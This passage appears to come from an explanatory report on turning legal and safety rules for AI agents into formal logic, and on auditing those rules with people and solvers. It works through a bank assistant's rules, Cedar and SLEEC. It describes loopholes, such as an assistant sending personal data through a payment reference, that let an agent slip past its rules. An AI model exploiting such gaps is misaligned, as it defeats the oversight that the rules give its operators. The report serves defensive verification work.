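A second safeguard is to have a model translate the formal rules back into ordinary language, so that a person or another model can compare that version with the source. *FMC* (2025) uses this for competition mathematics, where formal statements often pass the grammar check but lack a condition or specify the wrong result. The comparison should make it easy to spot the missing ban on closing complaints, or a permission mistranslated as a duty.

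Checking a rule by translating it back into English works less well when a function has a plausible name but computes the wrong thing. A model given `manager_obliged(manager, action)` will probably write "if the manager is obliged to perform the action", which matches the original sentence despite the error. To find the error, the model would have to work out what the function computes without relying on its name.

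In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that LLMs explain access policies fluently but cannot reason precisely about what the policies allow, even when judged against their own explanations. Their tool first computes the set of permitted requests, then uses an LLM to simplify the description of that set. In a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. A summary therefore seems much safer when it is based on a computed set of the requests a policy permits.

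*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on formalising mathematics, combines back-translation with other checks because no single check is sufficient. One check substitutes specific numbers, and another looks for vacuous proofs, which succeed only because their assumptions can never all hold. A similar check for legal rules could test whether there are cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't, which would have caught the code that required everyone to leave the room.

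### Tests that separate rival readings

Running the rules on examples tests their behaviour directly, but only some examples can reveal a given error. The tie rule had four tests. Three involved people who did have to leave, so code that always answered "yes" passed them. Only the fourth, a woman with a tie, could expose the error. A useful test for the satellite rule would put one spacecraft 400 km directly above the other, because the code would return a distance of zero instead of 400 km.

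Someone also has to compare the results with the expected ones. For the secretary rule, the model chose the right test and predicted the right answer, but it put the prediction in a comment, which the computer ignores. If the same line had been an automatic check, it would have reported the mismatch. Tests can also be wrong, as in Wiles's guard-dog example, where he wrote checks that reported failure even though the rules gave the right answers.

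The harder problem is knowing the right answer. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, 2025) points out that the correct result for a tax case often depends on how one interprets the statute. If the same model writes both the rules and the expected answers, the same misreading can make both wrong, and the tests will still pass.

Comparing related cases avoids part of this problem. A tester may not know what a taxpayer owes but may be sure that an extra deduction should never increase the tax. A team of small models with an agent that writes such tests had a worst-case pass rate of 45% on US tax code tasks, compared with 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But these tests miss errors that affect both cases equally, such as a wrong tax rate.

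### What computer-checked mathematics changes

In autumn 2026, AI agents completed formalisations that had seemed to need years of human labour. The AI company Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in the proof assistant Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days.

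A statute is tiny compared with the agents' 13 million lines of Lean, so the labour of writing formal rules should no longer be much of an obstacle. Checking that the rules are faithful to the text is a separate problem, and it is easier in mathematics, which has a formal statement to check against that law lacks. A program confirmed that the theorem the agents proved matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, a library that mathematicians maintain. Anyone who accepts that statement can trust the result without reading the proof, because Lean has checked every step from the axioms to the theorem.

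People will live under the formal version of R4 and every other rule in the bank's set, so a person can't check a single final line instead. Mistakes are also harder to notice than in mathematics. Axiom's agents found places where published papers had dropped a hypothesis, and Lean rejects a proof that needs an unstated assumption. A legal rule that is missing a condition triggers no such rejection and applies to more people than it should.

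In *interwhen* (2026), an LLM turns a written policy into a specification. It then writes a checking program in the proof assistant Lean, along with a proof that the program agrees with the specification. This rules out a large class of programming errors, but it does not show that the LLM translated the policy into the specification correctly.

A better comparison for a legal code may be Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library of about 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work. Other people will reuse its definitions, so the definitions have to be right as well. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving familiar theorems about it, since a wrong definition would probably make some of them false. Lawyers could similarly list consequences they are sure of, such as that no transfer follows a withdrawal of authority, and try to prove them with a solver.

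That would catch many mistakes in settled areas of law, but it would not help where lawyers disagree about the consequences and no court has ruled. The bank is better placed with its own rules, because it can decide what R4 means. Since language models make translation easy, the bank can generate many versions of the rule and have a solver list the cases where they differ, but someone at the bank still has to understand those cases well enough to choose a version.

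## Whether people can audit formal rules

Whoever or whatever writes the formal rules, someone else has to check them before the bank relies on them. Designers of rule languages often call their rules readable, but that word covers at least three abilities. Take the formula for R3, the bank's ban on transfers after a customer withdraws authority:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL T, C.
  transfers(T, C)
    IMPLIES (NOT withdraws(C)) SINCE authorises(C))
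```

A compliance officer who has learned the operators can read the rule aloud as "whenever the assistant makes a transfer for a customer, the customer has authorised it and has not since withdrawn that authorisation." She can probably also predict how it applies to a given case. For example, if Anna authorises transfers in January and withdraws her authorisation in March, a transfer in April breaks the rule.

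The third ability an audit needs is noticing when a rule permits something it shouldn't. Suppose the bank's log groups each day's events into a single time-point. Anna authorises transfers on Monday morning and withdraws the authorisation that afternoon. `SINCE` checks for withdrawals only at time-points after the authorisation, so it misses hers, and the formula allows transfers from her account on Tuesday and every day after that. To find this fault, the officer has to imagine a customer who does both things on one day and know how the log groups events.

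### A game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the third ability in *STL*. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they asked 62 adults to check rules for a blue player moving around a grid. Blue wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the stationary red players. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of MFOTL for quantities that change over time, such as a player's position.

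Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and a set of rules, drawn at random from 60, and chose one of three answers. Either every plan that obeys the rules wins, or some plan obeys them and loses, or no plan can obey them at all. Here is an invented example in the notation used for the bank, with time counted in steps:

```
EVENTUALLY[0,20] at_flag
AND EVENTUALLY[0,30] at_home
AND ALWAYS[0,30] NOT near_red
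```

These rules allow blue to lose, even though they look like a description of winning. If blue starts at home, the second line is already true at step 0, so a player that walks to the flag and stays there obeys all three lines and loses. One such plan makes the rules unsafe, so participants had to consider every plan the rules allow.

Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. However, the rules always led to a win in half of the 60 cases, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50% without looking at the rules.

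The participants approved rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were good and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Approving a bad rule is a more dangerous mistake for an auditor than rejecting a good one, which only means that someone has to check the rule again.

The experiment presented the rules as raw formulas, as decision trees or as English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Longer or more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, but the longest had only 49 symbols.

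Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who knew them best were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Three cited research on people to support this, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. Research on explainable AI in general has the same gap. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128, or 0.7%, that reported a study with people.

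### Working through examples

People might do better if they had to work through examples before answering. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this at the same laboratory with 55 adults and a similar game. Each participant judged ten cases, answering either that the rules always lead to a win or that they don't.

Two of the three groups had to draw plans on the map before they could approve or reject the rules. To approve them, participants had to draw three winning plans that obeyed the rules, and to reject them, one losing plan that obeyed the rules. For one of these two groups, a program checked whether each plan obeyed the rules.

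| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, excluding eight people who gave up. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider it unacceptable for most real uses.

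In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans that people drew broke the rules. But when the rules allowed a loss, the people who wrongly approved them were *more* likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the rules, presumably because they found three real wins and concluded that there were no losses. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

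Unlike the first experiment, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between good and bad rules. The tendency to approve may therefore depend on how the experimenter sets up the task.

### What trained readers get wrong

Most of these participants had little or no training in logic, but studies of trained readers are only somewhat reassuring. A British project in the 1990s studied how people reason about Z, a notation software engineers use to specify what a program should do. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggested that people make the same kinds of errors with formal descriptions as psychologists had found with everyday language.

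Vinter (1998) reported a series of such experiments in *Evaluating formal specifications*. According to Siu and colleagues, even computer scientists trained in Z showed a "matching bias", treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. For example, if a rule requires a manager's approval for every large transfer, an auditor with this bias might inspect the transfers marked "approved", although only unapproved transfers can break the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

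Siu and colleagues also cite a later study of students on a specification course. The students correctly answered 89% of questions that only required them to recognise Z's symbols, 79% of those about logical implications, and 63% of those about incomplete operations.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand linear temporal logic. They began after attending a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of it noticed. They then tested students and researchers who had already learned the logic, and found these error rates:

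| Readers | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading a formula was easier than writing one, but Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate `Red UNTIL Green` as "red is on until green is on" without knowing exactly what the formula requires. They therefore also showed people a formula with a particular sequence of events and asked whether the sequence satisfied it.

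In the logic, `p UNTIL q` is true only if q eventually happens, but many readers thought it was true even if q never happens. "Until" often works that way in English, since "stay here until I call" does not promise a call. The HIPAA example used `UNTIL` to require an answer to a request for records within 30 days. A reader who makes this mistake would think that an organisation could comply without ever answering, as long as answering never became feasible.

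The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without its opening `ALWAYS`, the bank's rule R4 would apply only to mistaken transfers at the first time-point in the log. The assistant could then make a mistaken transfer the next day, never tell the customer, and still comply with R4.

### From a robot game to legal rules

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how well people would check rules in a real workplace. Most of their participants were members of the public who had just learned the notation, whereas a compliance officer knows the business and may have spent years looking for loopholes. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants for this reason, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

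Many legal rules also have a simpler structure than the rules of the game. A player on a grid can choose a new direction at every step, so the number of possible plans is very large. A rule with three yes-or-no conditions and no reference to time has only eight cases, and an auditor can check them all. The results therefore apply more directly to R2, R3 and R4, which depend on sequences of events, than to R1.

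Other differences make real audits harder. Everyone in the experiments knew exactly what counted as losing, while a bank may not be able to define everything it wants to prevent. Real rules are also much longer. The follow-up used rules of up to 97 symbols, but the Catala program for French housing benefits runs to thousands of lines. An auditor would have to find faults that arise only when several provisions in distant parts of the program interact.

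Formal rules should be compared with ordinary legal prose, which is also hard to understand. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a test of 105 US attorneys on contract excerpts. According to MIT News, the lawyers recalled about 45% of what they read in the usual legal style and more than 50% of what they read in plain English. Nonlawyers recalled about 38% of the legal style. Recall doesn't measure whether a reader can find a loophole, but these scores are low enough that formal rules might be the better choice even if auditors often misjudge them. None of the experiments with formal rules compared them with a contract or policy in ordinary prose.

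### Law students and a planted error

The closest thing to an audit by lawyers is a small study of Catala. A Catala file places each piece of code directly below the article of law it translates, so a reviewer can compare the two without searching separate documents. The compiler can also turn the file into what the project calls a "lawyer-readable PDF".

Merigoux and colleagues showed the code for the beginning of section 121, the US tax rule on home sales, to 18 French law students with no programming experience. The students heard an introduction to the project and the law, read the code for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. They then had 15 minutes to ask the Catala team questions before filling in the questionnaire again. Most of the questionnaire was about how they felt, such as whether they could read the code "without getting a headache". Their answers were much more positive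 after the discussion.

The last question asked the students whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. The researchers had replaced a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to", so the code did not match the law. In the second round, seven students answered yes, and only two of those seven had spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour session, and it does show that some lawyers can find an error in code they have barely learned to read. But five of the seven students willing to certify the code had missed a reversed comparison, even though they had the law in front of them. The researchers attribute the many refusals to certify to the students' unfamiliarity with US tax law, but those refusals were correct because the code was wrong. They acknowledge that the study lacks scientific rigour. It also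 had no group that read the code separately from the law, so it can't show whether the side-by-side layout helps.

A reviewer who only compares each article with the code below it could still miss errors in how two articles interact, or in definitions that do not belong to any particular provision. Catala's *Tutorial* gives the example of what information the program stores about a person, and recommends collecting such definitions at the start of the file.

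Hublet and colleagues aim for a narrower group of readers. They want formal rules that legal experts can understand after moderate training. They think people with no experience of formal reasoning probably still won't be able to follow the rules, even in a friendlier notation.

### English that a computer can parse

Another approach is to make the formal language look like English. A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English or another human language, with a fixed grammar that lets a program give each sentence exactly one meaning. This avoids notation such as the formula about ties and blond hair, which most people could not read aloud.

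One of these languages, Attempto Controlled English, has done well in tests. *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (2013) describes an experiment in which 20 software engineering students and graduates saw a diagram of software components and judged statements about it, such as "Every component that uses a legacy-component is a core-component." The average number of correct answers out of ten was 9 for controlled English, 7.1 for Prolog and 6.1 for SOUL, a similar logic language. Guessing would give 5. In an earlier experiment with 64 people who had no higher education in computing or logic, more than 90% of the answers about controlled English were correct.

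This is good evidence that English helps with the second ability, predicting whether a statement holds in a given situation. It does not show that English helps people find loopholes, because the participants were shown the whole situation. When Siu and colleagues asked about every possible plan, English text did not help. But their text was a fairly literal translation of the formulas, and a well-designed controlled language might do better.

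There is less evidence that people can audit Logical English, a controlled language for law whose sentences a program translates into Prolog or a similar language (Kowalski, 2020, *Logical English*). Kowalski, Davila and Calejo, in *Logical English for legal applications*, say that people can read it without training in mathematics, computing or logic. Kowalski and Dávila, in *Logical English Demonstration*, list parts of loan agreements, insurance contracts and Italian citizenship law among the texts they have encoded, and report that the work helped to identify ambiguities. Finding ambiguities helps the people who write the rules, but it does not test whether anyone else can audit them.

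L4, a language from the company Legalese, also uses everyday phrases. In L4's style, R1 might look like this:

```
GIVEN message IS A Message
DECIDE `the message is forbidden` IF
    message `contains personal data`
    AND message `goes outside the approved list`
    AND NOT message `is needed to prevent serious harm`
```

In *From Vibes to Verification*, Gorissen, who works at Legalese, claims that people who don't program can audit L4 rules much as they would review a legal draft, but offers no test of this with readers. The rule above is easy to read, but it has a loophole. The bank's assistant can also make payments, and a payment usually has a reference line. If the assistant types a customer's home address there, it sends personal data without sending a message, so the rule does not apply. The original English rule forbade this because it covered any way of sending data.

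Familiar words can also mislead readers. In a language used by Greenman and colleagues' students, `after` meant "in the next state", but some students gave it its everyday meaning. The researchers renamed it `next_state`, which seemed to help. Logical English inherits a similar risk from Prolog's "not", which gave the wrong result for abandoned babies under the British Nationality Act, and the same rule would look even more trustworthy in smoother English.

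*CatalaBlocks* (Russo, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Catala code with a version that users build from visual blocks. The legal professionals in the test worked faster, made fewer errors and felt more confident with the blocks, but they wrote rules and did not audit them.

### Traces and worked cases

A trace lists the steps by which a program reached a result. For a message that R1 forbids, an L4 trace could show that the message contained personal data, that it went outside the list and that nobody needed it to prevent harm. Catala can produce a similar log that links each step to the passage of law behind it. Merigoux and colleagues think this log could be developed into an explanation for taxpayers, but they did not test it with taxpayers.

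A trace should help a customer or an official challenge a particular decision. It is less useful for finding loopholes, because it covers only the case that someone chose to run. For example, if nobody thinks to test a payment reference that contains an address, there will be no trace of how the rules handle it.

Some newer tools are meant to explain the rule itself. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes having a language model match each part of a formula to words in the original requirement, and discusses pictures that show the formula as a timeline. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a way for users to correct a specification without reading its syntax. Such explanations need testing with planted errors, because a language model can write a rule that reads well but is wrong.

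Asking people for their opinions is not enough to show whether they can audit formal rules. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated machine-written specifications of computer programs about as highly as the reference versions, but their ratings do not show whether they would have noticed a mistake. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people preferred the English text even though it did not make them more accurate.

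The most promising approach may be to have a program search for questionable cases and ask the auditor only whether each one is acceptable. People in the game searched badly, and judging a single case is much easier. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing examiners cases that only just satisfy the rules. In the bank example, such a case might be a second payment that brings the day's total to exactly 1,000 euros.

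A program can find cases for an auditor to check without being told in advance which results are bad. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that compares alternative translations of a rule and finds sequences of events on which they disagree. An auditor could look at such a sequence and decide which translation gives the right result, but this would not reveal a mistake that all the translations share. In a trial on traffic laws, the system's translations met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of the 106 laws that reviewers checked.

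Finding test cases is easier than choosing which ones to show reviewers. The tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala generates hundreds of thousands of test cases in under seven hours of computing time, far more than any lawyer could read. They leave adapting the tool for lawyers to future work. The best evidence that computed results help reviewers is still the user study of access policies by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers. Nobody seems to have run a similar study with lawyers and legal rules.

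Such a test could show the compliance officer Anna's case. Anna authorised transfers on Monday morning, withdrew her authorisation that afternoon and lost 500 euros on Tuesday to a transfer that the rules allowed. The officer could tell at once that this was wrong, without knowing what `SINCE` means.

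## Checking a set of rules by machine before it is used

A program can search for cases like Anna's before the assistant makes its first payment, provided that someone can describe what to look for.

Suppose the bank considers adding a rule that no single transfer may exceed 2,000 euros. To find out whether R2, the limit of 1,000 euros a day per recipient, already covers this, an SMT solver can look for a transfer that R2 allows and the new rule forbids. Let *s* be the amount the recipient has already received that day and *a* the new transfer:

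`s ≥ 0,  a > 0,  s + a ≤ 1000,  a > 2000`

No numbers satisfy all four conditions, so the new rule would be redundant. If its limit were 800 euros, the solver could return *s* = 0 and *a* = 900, a transfer that only the new rule would stop. Other questions about rules become searches in the same way:

| Question | What the solver looks for | If there is no such case |
|---|---|---|
| Do two rules conflict? | A situation in which one rule requires what the other forbids | They never conflict |
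| Is a rule redundant? | A case that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | The rule adds nothing |
| Do two versions allow the same things? | A case that one version allows and the other forbids | The versions are equivalent |
| Can a stated bad outcome still happen? | A case that obeys every rule and contains the outcome | The rules prevent it |
| Can the system still do its job? | A case that obeys every rule and achieves the purpose | The rules are too strict |

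When the solver proves that the case it is searching for cannot occur, the result holds for every case the language can describe, which no number of tests could establish. But a solver can do this for every set of rules only if the language is simple enough.

### Cedar and the interns

Amazon's engineers designed the access-control language Cedar with these searches in mind. An application sends Cedar's engine a request that identifies a user, an action and an object, along with circumstances such as the time. The engine answers "allow" or "deny". Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain the language with an imaginary application for shared to-do lists. Two of its rules are:

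```
permit (principal,
        action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
        resource == Application::"TinyTodo");

forbid (principal in Team::"interns",
        action == Action::"CreateList",
        resource == Application::"TinyTodo");
```

The "principal" is the user who makes the request. Any user may create a list or see which lists they own, but interns may not create lists. The engine allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. It refuses everything else, including requests that no rule covers, and the order of the rules does not affect the result.

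Defeasible logic lets a drafter rank any two rules, but in Cedar a ban always defeats a permission. The exception in R1, the bank's rule on personal data, therefore has to go inside the ban:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendMessage", resource)
when   { context.has_personal_data && !context.on_approved_list }
unless { context.needed_against_serious_harm };
```

A separate `permit` rule for emergencies would have no effect, so an auditor can rely on a ban without searching the other rules for a permission that overrides it. But anyone who wants to add an exception has to edit the ban itself.

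Now suppose a developer tidies up the to-do application by merging its two rules into one:

```
permit (principal,
        action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
        resource == Application::"TinyTodo")
unless { principal in Team::"interns" };
```

To compare the versions, Cedar's compiler turns each into a logical formula. Simplified, with "view" for seeing one's own lists, they are:

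```
old:  (create OR view) AND NOT (intern AND create)
new:  (create OR view) AND NOT intern
```

The solver then looks for a request for which the formulas give different results. It finds one in which an intern asks to see his own lists, which the old rules allowed and the new rule refuses. The developer can repair the rule by adding `&& action == Action::"CreateList"` to the part after `unless`. A second search then finds no difference.

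The repaired version is equivalent only because the example omits the application's rule that lets administrators do anything. If that rule were included, an administrator who was also an intern could create lists under the merged rule but not under the original ban. Few reviewers would think of that case, but a solver would find it without anyone having to specify it.

### Why the solver always answers

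Cutler and colleagues describe Cedar's translation into solver formulas as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no request that two sets of rules decide differently, none exists. Completeness means that the rules really differ on any request it finds. Decidability means that the solver can always reach an answer in finite time. Cutler and colleagues know of no earlier access-control language with all three properties.

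These properties depend on the limits of Cedar's rules, which contain no general loops, cannot change data, and can multiply a number only by a constant. Each rule therefore becomes a formula of limited size. The compiler also avoids statements about all users or all groups. For example, it states that no group may contain itself through a chain of other groups, but only for the finitely many users and groups that matter to the question. On three example applications, translating and answering a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough to check the rules after every edit, although real companies may have much larger sets of rules.

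Cedar also avoids the question that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved undecidable, which was whether some sequence of changes could give a user access to a file. The solver checks the rules against every possible arrangement of users, groups and lists, but does not model how one arrangement leads to another. If the owner of a list shares it with the interns, the application changes the data outside Cedar. The solver can show that interns may read a list if they are among its readers, but not whether they could ever become readers.

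Amazon's engineers also used the proof assistant Lean to check Cedar itself. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties they proved about a model of the language, including that a request is refused whenever a `forbid` rule applies and that the engine always finishes. The model is 1,673 lines of Lean, while the software that customers run is 15,693 lines of Rust, so the engineers compare the two on millions of random inputs every day. The proofs exposed four bugs and the random tests another 21.

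It is less clear how much of the translation for the solver they had proved correct by then. Cutler and colleagues call the compiler that does this translation verified, but Disselkoen and colleagues report that they were still writing its Lean model.

### Rules that need a memory

Cedar has no memory of past requests. The bank can write R2 in Cedar only if its own software keeps the running total and sends it with each request:

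```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource)
when { context.sent_today + context.amount > 1000 };
```

The solver treats `sent_today` as a number that could have any value. It can prove that Cedar refuses a transfer of 600 euros when `sent_today` is 600, but it can't prove that `sent_today` is correct. If the bank's software doesn't update the total, two payments of 600 euros both go through.

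A missing total is also dangerous. When a rule refers to missing information, its evaluation fails and the engine ignores the rule. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring this ban could let through a transfer of any size if another rule permits transfers. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes in advance, along with misspellings like `resource.pwner`. It checks the rules against a description of the data, so the bank would have to run it and make sure that real requests match the description.

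R3 needs similar help, because the bank's software would have to record whether a customer has withdrawn authority. R4 cannot be expressed in Cedar, because it requires the assistant to send a message and Cedar can only answer requests that something else makes.

### Duties with deadlines

Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto and elsewhere use a language that can state duties. It is called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, and most of its applications so far are robots and health systems. R4 is short in SLEEC:

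`when MistakenTransfer then TellCustomer within 24 hours`

A rule can also have exceptions, which start with "unless", and fallback duties, which start with "otherwise". Names that start with a capital letter stand for events, and names that start with a small letter stand for measurements, such as `userOccupied`.

SLEEC's simplicity limits what it can express. Its events have no variables, unlike the predicates in MFOTL, the temporal logic with data. If the assistant makes mistaken transfers from two customers' accounts on the same morning, a single `TellCustomer` event fulfils the duty to tell each of them, even if one is never told.

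Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define five faults that a program can look for in SLEEC rules:

- **Vacuous conflict.** A rule can never apply without some rule being broken. For example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, and another forbids opening them within 40 minutes of any request.
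- **Situational conflict.** A rule leads to an unavoidable breach, but only after certain events.
- **Redundancy.** The other rules already imply the rule.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** The rules rule out something the system is supposed to do. Suppose a robot should stay for at least 30 minutes with a person who has fallen. If it must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, it has to leave after 25 minutes at most.
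- **Insufficiency.** A stated bad outcome can happen even though the system obeys every rule.

Situational conflicts are the hardest to notice, because each rule may look sensible and the rules may work together on most days. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a robot that helps people at home. With simpler names, two of its rules are:

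```
alarm:  when SmokeAlarm
        then CallForHelp within 2 minutes

fall:   when PersonOnFloor
        then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
        unless (not userAgrees)
          then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
```

The robot must call for help after a smoke alarm. It must also call if it finds someone on the floor, unless that person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. The conflict can arise like this:

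1. At minute 0, the robot finds the user on the floor, and she declines help. The `fall` rule forbids a call until minute 4.
2. At minute 1, the smoke alarm goes off. The `alarm` rule requires a call by minute 3.
3. The robot has to call between minutes 1 and 3, but the ban covers that whole period. Whatever it does next, it breaks a rule.

If the alarm went off at minute 3 instead, the robot could wait until the ban ended and still call before minute 5. A reviewer who tried only that case would find no problem.

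An ordinary solver search looks for one case that satisfies a formula. Finding a situational conflict is more complicated, because it requires a history after which *every* continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by using the fact that each SLEEC duty or ban covers an unbroken period. Their tool looks for a history in which one or more bans cover all the time left to fulfil a duty. Any conflict it finds is real, but it misses conflicts in which no ban blocks a duty directly.

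Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then always has time to call after an alarm, but the rules protect the user's refusal for only a minute. The rule writers could instead make an exception for when a smoke alarm sounds. A solver can confirm that either repair removes the conflict, but it can't determine which treats the user better.

The same rules are also over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so `not userAgrees` is true and the robot must not call for help. The condition `not userAgrees` covers both refusal and silence, much as "not" had two meanings in the program for the British Nationality Act. Calinescu and colleagues add a measurement, `userResponsive`, and apply the ban only to people who respond. The robot must then be able to detect whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising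 whether anyone answers. The solver could find this fault only because someone had stated that the robot should help unresponsive people.

### What the checks found in practice

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including a care robot, a drone that treats diseased trees and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. The tool then analysed each system in less than a minute.

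| Fault | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The teams' own review may explain why no vacuous conflicts remained. The situational conflicts arose only in much rarer circumstances, when two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measurements had particular values.

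More than half of the faults were gaps in the rules, and every system had at least one. The teams mostly repaired their rules by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%). The program can find a gap only if someone has described the bad outcome, and people did not always agree on what was bad. One team had to discuss whether a patient should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor her health. The six false alarms came from descriptions that were too general.

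This is good evidence that a solver finds faults that careful reviewers miss. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could use the tool, because the people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though they did not help develop the method. Each system had only 15 to 39 rules, so the solver may not be as fast on a long statute.

An auditor also has to understand the case that the solver returns. The tool's first version listed every measurement at every moment. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version that shows only the measurements mentioned in the conflicting rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each used both versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. The test can't show how large the benefit is, because it had only four participants and used different problems for each version. Part of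 the gain also came from a new autocomplete feature.

### Words that the solver does not understand

Solvers treat predicate names as arbitrary labels, which can hide an obvious conflict. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give these two rules:

```
when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning
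```

A muted system cannot deliver a warning, but the solver treats muting and warning as unrelated events, so it reports no conflict. Someone has to specify that the two cannot happen together. GPT-4 suggested this relation when the researchers asked it how the system's abilities were connected. Because language models also suggest false relations, a program first removes those that contradict each other, and people who know the system then review the rest.

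The bank has the same problem with R1 and R4, which conflict if the customer's own address is missing from the approved list. A solver will find this conflict only if the bank has also stated that a message about a transfer contains personal data. Checking can therefore miss a conflict even when the solver and the two rules work as intended.

### Checking the design of an agent

An agent may disobey its rules even if they are consistent. Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for developing AI agents: list what the agent can do, write the rules, check them for faults, build the agent, and verify that it complies. They say developers should abandon the project if any stage fails and cannot be repaired.

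In the last stage, engineers describe the agent's behaviour in a diagram with an exact meaning, and a program searches for a course of events that the diagram allows but the rules forbid. In one example, the designers of the home robot had mistakenly let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The program found a case in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot called for help after five minutes, although the user agreed to the call and the rule required it within four.

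Checking rules against a diagram of an agent's behaviour catches design errors before anyone gets hurt, but only if the diagram is accurate. Engineers can draw an accurate diagram for a robot controller they designed step by step. When a large language model chooses the next action, nobody has an equally reliable description of its behaviour, so developers also need to check its actions as they happen.

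### Two counters are enough

R2 needs a running total, and even very simple questions about rules may be undecidable in a language that can keep totals. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an email and payments assistant with rules much like R1, R2 and R3. Ray asks whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. A bank would want to know this, because a ban that can never apply is probably a mistake.

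Suppose the rules can use two counters, such as the number of open complaints and the number of pending approvals. Rules can raise a counter, lower it, and test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, using only instructions like these:

```
line 5:  add 1 to A, then go to line 7
line 7:  if B = 0, go to line 2;
         otherwise subtract 1 from B and go to line 9
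```

Ray translates any such program into rules. The rules keep track of the current line and the two counters, and each new event carries out one line. They forbid only an event that takes the program to its final line, "halt", so they forbid something if and only if the program halts. A checker that could answer Ray's question for every set of rules could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

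As with the office rules, this limit applies only to checking in advance. While the rules are in use, a computer can still carry out one line at a time and check whether the next event is forbidden.

### Why the bank's daily limit is easier

Ray also proves that the question is decidable for a restricted class of rules with counters. In this class, counters can only rise, and rules can compare a counter only with a fixed number. Each customer or recipient can have a separate counter, but an action can read and change only the counter for its own customer or recipient.

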